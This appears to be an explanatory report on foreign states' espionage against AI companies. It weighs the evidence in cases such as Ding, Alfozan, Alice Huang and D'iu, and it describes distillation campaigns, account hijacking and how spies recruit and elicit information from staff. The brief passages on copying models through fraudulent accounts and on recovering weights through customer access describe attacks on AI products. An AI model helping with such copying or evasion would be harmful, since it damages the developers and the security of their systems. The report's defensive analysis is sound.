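# Foreign espionage against AI companies and the protection of staff outside the office

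## What do AI companies hold that a foreign state would want, and who can reach it?

Foreign espionage against AI companies is a state's attempt to obtain, without permission, what advanced AI developers in another country keep private. Most targets are frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and stopping spying by foreign intelligence services. A private company's security staff share this work with the company's own government.

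In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for China. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and accused him of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, carried by The Indian Express. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which cites the Financial Times.

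The Google engineer took technical documents, and the recorder at OpenAI, if the charge is right, was there to capture conversations. A foreign state has reason to want technical methods and confidential plans, as well as the trained models themselves, a working login to the company's systems, and facts about employees that could be used to pressure them.

### Trained models and the methods behind them

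Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the think tank RAND, described them as a developer's "crown jewels" because they are the product of everything the company spent on data, computing power and research. A state with a copy could use the model almost at once and retrain it for its own purposes. It would need engineers who can operate a model that large and chips to run it, though far fewer chips than the training took.

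How long a copied model stays useful depends on what it is used for. A model that can find software flaws today will still be able to find them next year, but it quickly becomes less useful for catching up with the frontier. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up report on methods rather than model files, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power behind frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while better methods have added roughly another threefold. Together, these gains would leave a model copied today about fifteenfold behind in effective computing power a year later.

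Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for improving models, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick for making a finished model reason better or run more cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, getting a year's worth of another developer's methods is nearly equivalent to tripling one's own hardware. Stolen methods can also improve later models, which stolen weights do to a lesser degree. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that learned it before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model it trained from then on.

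In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), Andrew Grotto, a cyber official in the Obama and Trump White Houses, said that someone who steals a chipmaker's secrets must still find the means to build the hardware, whereas a thief can reuse AI quickly because it is code. He is surely right that AI is easy to copy, but a training recipe is worth little to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Even a recipe that seems cheap may require very expensive hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one well-known model. That sum left out all the earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

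For China in particular, the difficulty is computing power. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith's 2026 testimony to the House intelligence committee, cited an estimate that Huawei may produce only one or two percent as much advanced AI computing capacity this year as the United States. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, was arguing for tighter controls, and the estimate leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad or smuggle in. Still, a shortage anywhere near that size limits what a thief can do with a stolen method, and makes any method that saves computing power more worth stealing. A thief without enough chips can also sell the secret to someone who has more.

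Some algorithmic secrets give an advantage for weeks and others for years, until a better method comes along or somebody else has the same idea. Model weights are large files, which helps defenders somewhat, but a decisive idea may fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's expert workshop thought that something as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

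### Plans, logins and private lives

A foreign state can use a company's business and government plans without any chips, as long as it has a person able to act on them. These plans include partnership terms, unannounced products, talks with ministries and executives' travel schedules. A government bargaining with a lab over a data centre or an investment would like to know the lab's lowest price, and any intelligence service would like to know which hotel the lab's chief executive has booked. Most of this information loses its value on a known date, when the parties sign or the executive flies home, although a company's longer-term strategy may stay useful for a year or more.

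The Alfozan case is the clearest public example, although the allegations remain unproven. Meetings in the bugged room often covered proprietary research, government engagements and commercial relationships, prosecutors wrote in a filing described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, and OpenAI executives met government officials there around the time somebody installed the device. Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan photographed a confidential document setting out terms between OpenAI and another company, and that he repeatedly asked an internal AI tool about OpenAI's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, according to Antena 3. His lawyers say the government has shown no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence, and portray him as an over-curious tinkerer. OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights,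 source code or customer data, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026). If both the prosecutors and the company are right, a person can do serious harm without reaching any of these.

Working access means a live account, a password or a connected laptop. It is attractive because the holder can keep coming back for whatever the company has written since the last visit. How much one account can reach depends on how the company organizes its files. Five people told Reuters anonymously that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The company replied that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the shared one contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models.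 Both accounts can be true, and they leave open how much other valuable material the shared repository holds. Its size and disorder may once have deterred intruders, but they offer less protection now that AI agents can read through it.

Hacktron AI, a security firm, said that three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps against similar attacks, The Indian Express reported. To benefit from such access, a state needs someone who knows what to look for, and it needs to stay unnoticed. The access becomes worthless when the company closes the account, which might happen within hours or, with a trusted employee, after years.

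An AI company stores what its customers type, and a government that hunts its critics abroad could want that more than any training method. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* reports the conviction of a man who passed users' private information to Saudi Arabia. He had managed media partnerships for the Middle East and was neither a researcher nor an engineer.

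Personal facts about employees reveal nothing about AI, but they can give a state a hold over someone who can reach the other items on the list. Randy Watt, whose firm carries out threat assessments for companies, told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Mint, that spies may be looking for secrets with which to exploit or blackmail individuals. A state can use debts, affairs, or relatives who live within its reach. It can also create a secret by persuading an employee to do a small favour and explaining afterwards that it was a crime. The state needs a patient officer to apply the pressure. Personal facts can remain useful for a long time, since family ties last for decades. They stop being useful mainly when the employee tells the employer about the threat or no longer knows anything worth having.

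### Who can reach what

Researchers know the algorithmic secrets and carry many of them in memory. The engineers who build a method into the product and the technicians who keep the systems running also have to learn it, and each additional person might leak it. Infrastructure engineers, who operate the clusters used to train and run models, are closest to the weights and to the credentials that open other systems. Executives know the plans, and although they may understand less of the mathematics than their staff, they are briefed on everything and their movements are easier to predict.

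Engineers placed with customers know how the company adapts its models and what the customer is paying for, and they use company laptops in buildings the company does not guard. RAND's 2024 study treated a customer's own premises as one of five settings in which weights need protection. In that setting, the weights file itself is stored outside the company. Contractors range from programmers with nearly as much access as employees to suppliers who see a single system.

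Cleaners and kitchen staff usually have no login, so they cannot reach the model weights, but little else is out of their reach. According to unnamed sources in the Mint story, OpenAI tells employees to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners or cooks. There is some historical basis for this precaution. In 2004, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and planted microphones in the cabinet room during negotiations over oil.

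Access to personal facts about employees is the hardest to assign to any one group. Human-resources staff and security investigators hold files, but a colleague at the next desk may know more, and so may anyone who reads an employee's social media.

An insider is someone with authorised access who misuses it, whether by choice, for money or under pressure. RAND's researchers put a lone insider in the same class of threat as a team of ten professional hackers with several months and up to $1 million to spend, reasoning that a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. Former employees are also a risk, because AI staff change employers often and a researcher who has left may not recognise that something he remembers is a trade secret.

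### Outside the fence

Feith told the committee that the United States lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons because Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The project's weapons laboratory stood in the New Mexico desert. Its isolation did not keep the spies out, but it did limit the number of places where a stranger could approach a physicist. Employees of today's AI labs, by contrast, travel, change jobs, publish research and work with contractors and cloud providers over very large commercial networks.

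AI companies have given up that advantage for understandable reasons. The field grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their work openly, and the labs have tried to keep some of that openness because it attracts recruits and seems to produce breakthroughs. They also sell products, so staff have to visit customers. As a result, much of the work goes on in homes, shared offices, conference halls and hotels. A company can keep its weights on guarded servers, but staff in the field, meaning employees and contractors who work away from company offices, carry its algorithmic secrets in their memory whether or not they take a laptop.

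For the highest level of protection, meant to withstand the best efforts of the most capable states, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list government-style clearances, travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and even living quarters on site. A company that adopted these measures would resemble a weapons laboratory. The researchers doubt that companies could manage all of them without government help.

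### Three ways in

A state can break into a company's computers, work through people, or question the public product. Feith used nearly the same division when he told Congress what government and the labs should organise against. A state can reach anything the company stores by breaking into its computers from abroad. Questioning the product includes distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Researchers have also recovered a small part of the weights of OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. But questioning the product will not reveal a term sheet or an executive's itinerary.

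Feith's heading for the risk from people, "insider compromise", is too narrow because many people who give away information do so without betraying anyone. Elicitation means drawing out information through ordinary-seeming conversation, without asking for a secret outright. AI researchers are unusually vulnerable to it because they enjoy talking about their work and often cannot tell which details are confidential and which will soon be published. When RAND's team adapted its catalogue of attacks on model weights to cover attacks on methods, it added six, five of which rely on watching, listening or talking.

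The team consulted twenty specialists at and around a workshop in May 2025, and they ranked human intelligence above every other category of threat. The group was small, several of its members had careers in security, and nobody has a count of actual thefts to compare with the ranking. The routes also overlap in practice. For example, a spy who coaxes a password out of an engineer at a conference can then use it to break into the company's computers.

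## Which states are targeting AI companies, and how strong is the evidence?

The evidence against China is the strongest, because it includes a conviction. The evidence against Russia includes an indictment, but the company targeted makes defence software and is not a frontier lab. Prosecutors have charged a Saudi engineer who worked at OpenAI, but they have not accused him of working for Saudi Arabia. The public evidence that North Korea is interested in AI companies consists mainly of one security firm's claims.

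### How much weight a claim can bear

A conviction deserves the most weight, because a jury has found the case proved after the defence had a chance to challenge the evidence. A charge comes next, because it commits prosecutors to specific facts that they will have to prove in public, though the defence has yet to answer. Official statements rank below charges. Officials may know a great deal that they cannot publish, but they have policies to defend and nobody cross-examines them. Security vendors, which sell protection against hackers, see break-ins on their customers' networks first-hand, but outsiders can seldom check how a vendor decided which country was responsible. Anonymous sources in the press come last, because readers cannot judge who is talking or why.

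This order reflects how easily others can check a claim, and a claim near the bottom may still be true. A newspaper report based on interviews with a dozen unnamed officials may be right when a single named official is wrong. Denials by the accused government are little evidence either way, because it would deny spying whether or not it had done any.

Many of the people who warn about espionage also profit from the fear of it. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites the chief executive of Strider, a private intelligence firm, as saying that spies target Big Tech "in the same way" as countries. That claim gives Big Tech a reason to hire firms like his. Former officials can profit too, as *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) puts the pay for former spies at up to $500,000. The AI companies themselves want government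 help against theft, and some want tighter limits on chip sales to China.

### China

The strongest case is against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted in January. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS's account of a New York Times investigation. American law defines economic espionage as stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government or its agents, so the jury did not have to find that a Chinese intelligence officer had sent Ding.

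Most of the public evidence about what Chinese intelligence itself is doing comes from unnamed officials. Buckley and Barnes, in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, spoke to serving and former officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. The officials said the Ministry of State Security, China's top espionage agency, had been running a secret campaign for at least two years to obtain advanced AI chips. The minister, Chen Yixin, reportedly set up a team under his direct control that helps Chinese companies smuggle chips past export controls and gathers intelligence on the chip industry and its suppliers.

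Part of this account can be checked. In April, Chen wrote in a Communist Party journal about the need for technologies that "cannot be obtained by asking, buying or pleading". His article is good evidence of what the ministry wants, but it isn't evidence that the ministry has anyone inside a lab. The campaign the officials describe is also about chips, which China needs more urgently than foreign algorithms.

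The same campaign has drawn great interest in Washington to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. US officials say the ministry was working with her to spy on Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who is not related to her. According to GeekWeek's *Odkrycia naukowe jako broń. Szpiedzy od wieków polują na wynalazki*, American intelligence reports describe regular contact between her and a ministry officer from spring 2025 to autumn 2026. But this contact does not prove that she worked for him, and GeekWeek adds that the evidence shown to congressional staff raised doubts about whether a foreign service was directing events.

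A confidential analysis by Strider helped trace about $3.6 billion of Chinese government funding through companies associated with her family or business contacts. Some of the money went to data centres that received Nvidia chips, but the research did not establish that the Chinese military had used their computing power, according to The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026). China calls the espionage allegations, which American officials made, "pure fabrication". Jensen Huang wrote to House committee leaders that he does not believe she was a spy. Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?* reports that he resigned in November and that Nvidia's board took him back eleven days later, saying senior US officials had advised that his return posed no risk to national security.

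Public information about Chinese hacking comes mostly from security vendors. CrowdStrike (2026) announced in June that China-linked groups were behind more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies. It named five groups that targeted technology more than any other industry: Murky Panda, Mustang Panda, Overcast Panda, Sunrise Panda and Warp Panda. That figure can only cover intrusions that CrowdStrike detected and felt able to attribute, so it depends partly on who the company's customers are and which hackers it has learned to recognise.

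"Technology companies" is also a much larger class than AI developers. Neither eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) nor The Washington Times (2026) mentions a frontier lab among the victims. Both report that Murky Panda used password spraying against more than 340 organisations, most of them American. In password spraying, hackers try one common password on many accounts so that no single account locks them out. The figure counts the organisations the group targeted, so it doesn't show how many it broke into.

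CrowdStrike's evidence that Chinese hackers break into technology firms deserves to be taken seriously, but its explanation of their motive goes beyond its numbers and is much harder to check. The company said the hackers were after AI capabilities that China could not build fast enough by itself. However, according to eWeek, the same groups also wanted access to their victims' customers, and that is reason enough to break into a technology company with no AI worth stealing. CrowdStrike is also a listed company that sells the defences it recommends.

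Proofpoint, another security vendor, said that a China-aligned group had posed as a former White House official and as an Anthropic employee to get the logins of AI policy experts (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). These experts may know a good deal about what governments and labs are planning, but they do not hold model weights.

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that American agencies had fallen behind. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's spy ministry would now be looking at companies that build frontier models. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said two decades of counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese agents in American firms. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*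 (2026) reports these judgements but no new case of spying on a lab.

The witnesses had served presidents of both parties, and some had presumably read secret reports that the public has not, which gives their views some weight. But Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's adviser on AI, testified eighteen months after that administration ended, and McMaster had left office years before ChatGPT existed. Their testimony is better understood as informed reasoning about what a spy agency would want. Cilluffo and another witness, Seth Jones, lead security research centres, whose work matters more when the threat is large, although this is no reason to think that they exaggerated.

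### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, doesn't require a spy. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. In February 2026, three American companies said that Chinese rivals were distilling their models on an industrial scale.

Anthropic said that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, aimed largely at coding and using software tools. DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade another model's answers, and the scores could then be used to train that model. Commercial go-betweens supplied the accounts and replaced banned ones within hours. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs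 while evading its restrictions, and Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) collects these disclosures and argues for sanctions.

The labs are good witnesses to the copying because they can see the traffic in their own records. But they compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders have to trust their word on who was behind the accounts. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, backed the accusation in a memo saying that foreign entities "principally based in China" were distilling American systems on an industrial scale. China rejected the allegations, eWeek reports. The February disclosures were about Chinese companies and do not show that the Chinese state ordered the campaigns.

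It is unsettled whether distillation is legally theft. Just Security's article acknowledges that whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets is a novel question, and that American labs are accused of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet.

Distillation is a good substitute for espionage for some purposes and a poor one for others. A company that wants its model to write better code can gather millions of worked examples from a lab's model without recruiting anybody. However, it does not learn how the lab trained the model, and it can copy only models the lab has put on sale, not those the lab keeps for its own use. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improves the copier's model. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and nobody knows how long the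 gap would have been without distillation. Being able to distil somewhat reduces a state's reason to steal a finished model, but leaves it with almost as much reason to steal the methods for building the next one.

### Russia

In November a federal grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian national, on charges of acting as an agent of Russia in a campaign against employees of a Silicon Valley technology and defence company. He is also charged with interstate stalking and identity-document fraud, and could face up to 21 years in prison. Prosecutors did not name the company, but a person familiar with the investigation identified it as Palantir, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*. Ukraine uses Palantir's software in its war with Russia.

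The allegations are unusually specific, but no court has tested them yet. Prosecutors say that D'iu entered the country from Mexico in July, followed employees from the company's offices and photographed laptop screens at nearby cafes. They also say that he carried ten handwritten addresses, at least five linked to employees' homes, and that his co-conspirators told him he was working for "the Motherland". *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) reports that Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI counterintelligence official, said the Russian government had recruited, directed and funded D'iu. Russia's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A person familiar with the company's thinking said that the attempted breach had failed.

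If the charges are proven, they will show that Russia was willing to send a man to California to watch and frighten technology workers. They would be weaker evidence that Russia wants AI secrets. Craig Missakian, the top federal prosecutor in San Francisco, said the motive was the company's help to Ukraine, and nothing in the case suggests that Russia was looking for a training method. A frontier lab that supplied Ukraine's forces might be targeted for the same reason.

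### The Gulf states

The Times investigation names Persian Gulf states among the powers that threaten American AI companies. The best-known case involves Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer who has pleaded not guilty to planting a recorder at OpenAI. Prosecutors have charged him with a single count of intercepting oral communications. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* reports that they have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. According to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*, they have said they have no evidence that he acted for a foreign government.

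The suspicion of a Saudi connection therefore rests on circumstantial evidence. Prosecutors say the many recordings on his computer included one of a meeting with representatives of a foreign government, and Amar Ujala's *एआई कंपनियों में जासूसों की बढ़ी मांग* (2026) reports that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. The investigation continues. IANS and NDTV report the defence's account but no reply from the Saudi government.

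Saudi Arabia has used an insider at an American technology company before. A jury convicted a former Twitter employee of passing users' private information to the Saudi government. The conviction makes a Saudi operation at an AI company more plausible, but it has no bearing on whether Alfozan was part of one. It also gives no reason to suspect other Gulf governments, and the public evidence about them is even thinner.

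### North Korea

CrowdStrike said in its June report that North Koreans were using AI-enhanced fake identities and US front companies to gain remote access to technology firms. It linked another North Korean group to the compromise of Axios, a free software component that programmers download about 100 million times a week. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) added that North Korea-linked hackers had hidden harmful code in 131 trusted software packages that AI developers install for use with AI frameworks.

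These claims come from one vendor, and press accounts of the June report include no response from Pyongyang. The claims also point to a different motive, which is money. The Washington Times reports that CrowdStrike found that North Korean cyber operations send illicit revenue directly into the country's weapons programmes. A government that wants money may find an AI company attractive because it pays well and has valuable accounts to break into, and may not care much how the company trains its models. However, anybody who gets in for the money could presumably sell what they found.

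### Whether attempts are increasing

The New York Times reported on 2 December 2026 that foreign spies were targeting leading AI companies more often and more aggressively. Its reporters used court records and more than twenty interviews with former law enforcement officials, company employees and security experts. The court records document only a handful of cases, too few to establish a trend, so the claim of an increase relies more on people who work in the field. For instance, a member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex to gain someone's trust, had nearly doubled in a year.

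That is one unnamed person's estimate for one company. Google also warned its staff about spies this year, and employees who have just been warned will notice and report more suspicious strangers even if the number of spies hasn't changed. Key4biz reports that the White House claimed a 42 percent rise in counterintelligence arrests in 2025, but that could mean either that there were more spies or that investigators worked harder.

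The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency identified about 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025 in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000. The agency therefore identified roughly one incident for every eight reports, compared with one for every twelve in the earlier period. Companies may have stopped reporting trivial contacts, or analysts may have become readier to classify a contact as an attempt, but the totals are not enough to tell which.

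Neither number can measure attempts on AI labs. The figures cover defence contractors and universities with security clearances, which includes aircraft and missile makers but excludes any AI company without a clearance. If a stranger questions a lab's researcher at a conference, the incident is counted only if the lab has a clearance, the researcher recognises what happened, and someone reports it. Attempts on the labs could have tripled in 2025 without noticeably changing the total, or fallen while attempts on aircraft makers rose.

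*China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026) cites former FBI officials who said that technology companies and the government had sometimes played down or suppressed suspected espionage cases to protect business interests. It also describes spying in Silicon Valley by American allies, including France and Israel. The usual list of hostile states may be too short, because the US government has less reason to publicise cases against allies.

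### Jacob Coxon's ninety percent

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned in September 2026. In a podcast interview soon afterwards, he said he was 90 percent certain that China already had spies in both companies.

Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) gives the fullest account of the basis for Coxon's claim. Coxon said that people inside the companies talked about it, sometimes as a joke, though he took it seriously. He accused no particular employee and acknowledged that he was not an expert in security procedures. He offered no evidence, according to World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告*, and Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Coxon also argued that an American lead would be worth little because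 China could catch up through theft at any moment, an argument that supports the slowdown he wants.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also said in March 2025 that he assumed foreign spies had already obtained some sensitive information from AI companies, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. He was asking for government help at the time. He named no case either, so his assumption does not count as a second piece of evidence.

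The assumption may still be correct, and arithmetic shows why it is tempting. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of secretly working for a foreign state. The chance that at least one is a spy is then about 95 percent. If the individual chance is one in ten thousand, the chance of at least one spy drops to about 26 percent. Both individual rates are invented, and nobody outside an intelligence service can say which is closer to the truth. Coxon's 90 percent depends on a guess about the individual rate, which he could not have learned from office jokes.

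## How do foreign agents approach employees outside the office?

Some spies apply for jobs at AI labs under false identities. According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors it expects this to keep happening. A state can also approach someone who already works at a lab, and it has good reason to do so away from the office, where no guard or colleague will notice the meeting.

### The stages of a recruitment

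Intelligence services treat recruitment as a series of steps. An officer finds a person with access, studies that person's needs and weaknesses, builds a relationship, makes a request, and then keeps the new source under control. The employee experiences these steps as mostly pleasant events and may not see that they are connected until the officer makes the request.

An intelligence officer who wants a particular training method looks for people who know it. Research papers list their authors, and LinkedIn profiles often name a person's team. The officer can also advertise a job and wait for people with access to apply. At this point the employee notices at most a connection request from a stranger.

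Next the officer works out what might persuade the person to cooperate. Mark Trott, who worked in counterintelligence at the FBI's San Francisco office for more than a decade and is now at a security company, said that spies try to know a target better than he knows himself. They search documents and social media for weaknesses, and sometimes hire private detectives to learn his routine, according to World Journal's *矽谷籠罩間諜陰霾 AI大廠發出警告*. Debt is an obvious weakness, but loneliness or a grudge about a promotion may be just as useful to the officer. The employee might notice only that a new acquaintance asks good questions and remembers the answers.

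An agent who knows an employee's routine can arrange a meeting that looks accidental. The two turn out to have the same hobby, meet again, and start doing each other small favours. Work may not come up for months. The employee sees this as a friendship, since most friendships start this way.

The first request is usually small and often legal, such as an opinion on an industry trend or an introduction to a colleague. Later requests go further, but the employee hears a slightly awkward question from someone he likes or someone who pays him. That question may be his first chance to realize what is going on, and refusing will mean losing a friend or an income.

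Once an employee has handed over something he shouldn't have, the officer has proof of it and can threaten to expose him. The officer may never need to if the money is good and the friendship feels real. They also need a safe way to pass messages and money. In 2025 the Justice Department charged two people with working for China's Ministry of State Security. It alleged that they had helped with a "dead drop", a payment left in a hiding place for someone to collect, and had helped look for new recruits in the US military. A source who knows his colleagues well can start the same process with one of them.

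Trott added that an intelligence service loses interest in people who no longer have access to anything it wants. An agent who has befriended an employee may stop calling after the employee moves to a less sensitive job.

### Strangers who ask about work

Many approaches never reach recruitment, because an agent can learn enough from a single conversation. Drawing out information this way, known as elicitation, works largely because people like to correct mistakes. For example, an agent at a conference bar might remark to a researcher that her lab must have doubled its training data to get its latest results. If she knows the improvement came from something else, she will find it hard to say nothing, and even "it wasn't the data" tells him not to spend money on more data. He can try similar remarks on several of her colleagues without any of them feeling that they have given anything away.

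The best-known recent approach took place at an Equinox gym in New York early in 2026. An engineer in Google's AI division told the New York Times, on condition of anonymity, that a woman had spoken to him there. According to IANS, she said she came from a small Californian town near the one where he grew up. Key4biz reports that she also said she shared his love of climbing. He declined an invitation to dinner. Key4biz says he met her again near his hotel the next day, but IANS mentions only that she suggested lunch there. Something felt wrong to him, so he reported her to Google's security team, which later told him that she was most likely a spy.

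A second person confirmed the engineer's account to the newspaper, so he probably did meet the woman and report her. That confirmation is weaker evidence that she was a spy. Two climbers from the same part of California could meet in a New York gym by chance, or she might have pretended to climb because she was attracted to him. Google's team may have had better grounds for suspicion, such as a false name or an earlier approach to another employee. He reported her before she had asked for anything secret, so it is unclear whether she wanted a conversation, an affair or a long-term source.

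Mint describes a scenario that OpenAI uses in staff training, in which a stranger keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground with a child, befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work. OpenAI may have based it on something real, but it is not a reported case, and retellings that leave out the word "scenario" make it sound like one. The scenario is well chosen because parents have a reason to be at the same playground every week, and it feels rude to be suspicious of someone who is there with a child.

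Conferences bring people with access to sensitive information together in one place, with their names on badges. James Mulvenon, chief intelligence officer at Pamir Consulting, said that two Chinese women tried to get into a conference his firm held in Virginia about the risks of Chinese investment. They had no invitations but knew all about the event, and security turned them away, according to TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware*. They may have been spies, or they may have been analysts or journalists who wanted to hear what an American consultancy was telling its clients about China.

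### Honey traps

An October 2025 article in The Times of London, retold by TechSpot, cited sources who said that China and Russia were using "sex warfare" against American technology workers. Mulvenon said he was receiving large numbers of sophisticated LinkedIn requests from the same type of attractive young Chinese woman. These requests are weak evidence of espionage, because romance and investment scammers send similar messages. A former counterintelligence officer described a more serious case, in which a Russian operative married an American aerospace employee while running a long-term intelligence operation. He said such marriages were very common but gave no count, and the employee did not work in AI.

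Another OpenAI training story is about an American diplomat in Russia. Spies sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, then a redhead when he declined, and then a young man. Mint's sources understood the story to mean that this could also happen to OpenAI's employees. Such a crude approach is probably easier to recognise than one from someone who befriends an employee slowly.

In the case that has drawn the most attention, US officials allege that Alice Huang spied on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China denies the allegation, and Jensen Huang does not believe it. The two began an affair while she was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. Reuters could not reach her for comment.

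The dates complicate the idea that China sent her to seduce him. He testified that the relationship ran from late 2024 to early 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. GeekWeek described American intelligence reports that she was in regular contact with a ministry officer from spring 2025. If both dates are right, the relationship began before that contact. The ministry may have learned of the relationship and tried to exploit it, or it may have been in touch with her earlier than American intelligence knew. The contact may also have been about something else, such as chips.

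Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board at first turned down Huang's offer to return. When the board reinstated him on 23 November, it cited his candour, his ability to lead and senior US officials' assurance about national security. Those officials served a president who had pressed for the reinstatement, and they did not explain their assurance, so it carries less weight. Rediff's *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, Citing No National Security Risk* (2026) reports that a committee of independent directors is still investigating the allegations and that the board has set up another committee to oversee national security and export controls.

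The congressional hearings in December did not settle whether Alice Huang was a spy. House committee leaders questioned Jensen Huang in private on 1 December and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, the next day. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Teter said that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China, which he had not mentioned the day before. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Nvidia declined to comment. A spy would want the job because it would have given her a place inside the company, but any businesswoman with good contacts in China might have wanted it too.

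On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had given her no sensitive information and had not told the board about the relationship. The Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports that senators from both parties doubted his answers and that the chairman said he was willing to subpoena the board. After the hearing, Nvidia pointed to new measures to strengthen its national security safeguards, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*.

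One of Huang's answers matters whether or not she was a spy, because an executive who does not think of himself as a target has little reason to report a new relationship to anyone. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he had known that he would be a prime target for Chinese intelligence, Huang replied that he had been going to China for 25 years and that Nvidia had started as a video game company, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, had told technology leaders in 2023 that geopolitics concerned them even if it did not interest them, Albeu reports.

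### Have honey traps doubled?

The Google security employee's estimate that suspected honey traps nearly doubled in a year can include only encounters that colleagues notice, find odd and report. As a hypothetical example, if spies made 100 romantic approaches a year and employees reported one in ten, the security team would count ten. If training raised the reporting rate to one in five, the count would double even if the number of approaches stayed the same. Nervous employees may also inflate the count by reporting innocent strangers.

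The timing favours the sceptics. The article about "sex warfare" appeared in October 2025 and quickly became a joke on social media. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then warned their staff during 2026. An engineer who met a suspiciously charming woman in 2024 might only have told his friends, but by 2026 he could recognise the encounter as possible espionage and knew where to report it at work.

There are also reasons to think some of the increase is real. AI secrets have become more valuable, and Key4biz reports that many of the attempts involved employees of Google's AI division, as one would expect if spies were choosing their targets carefully. But AI staff have probably also paid the most attention to the warnings, so the pattern fits both explanations.

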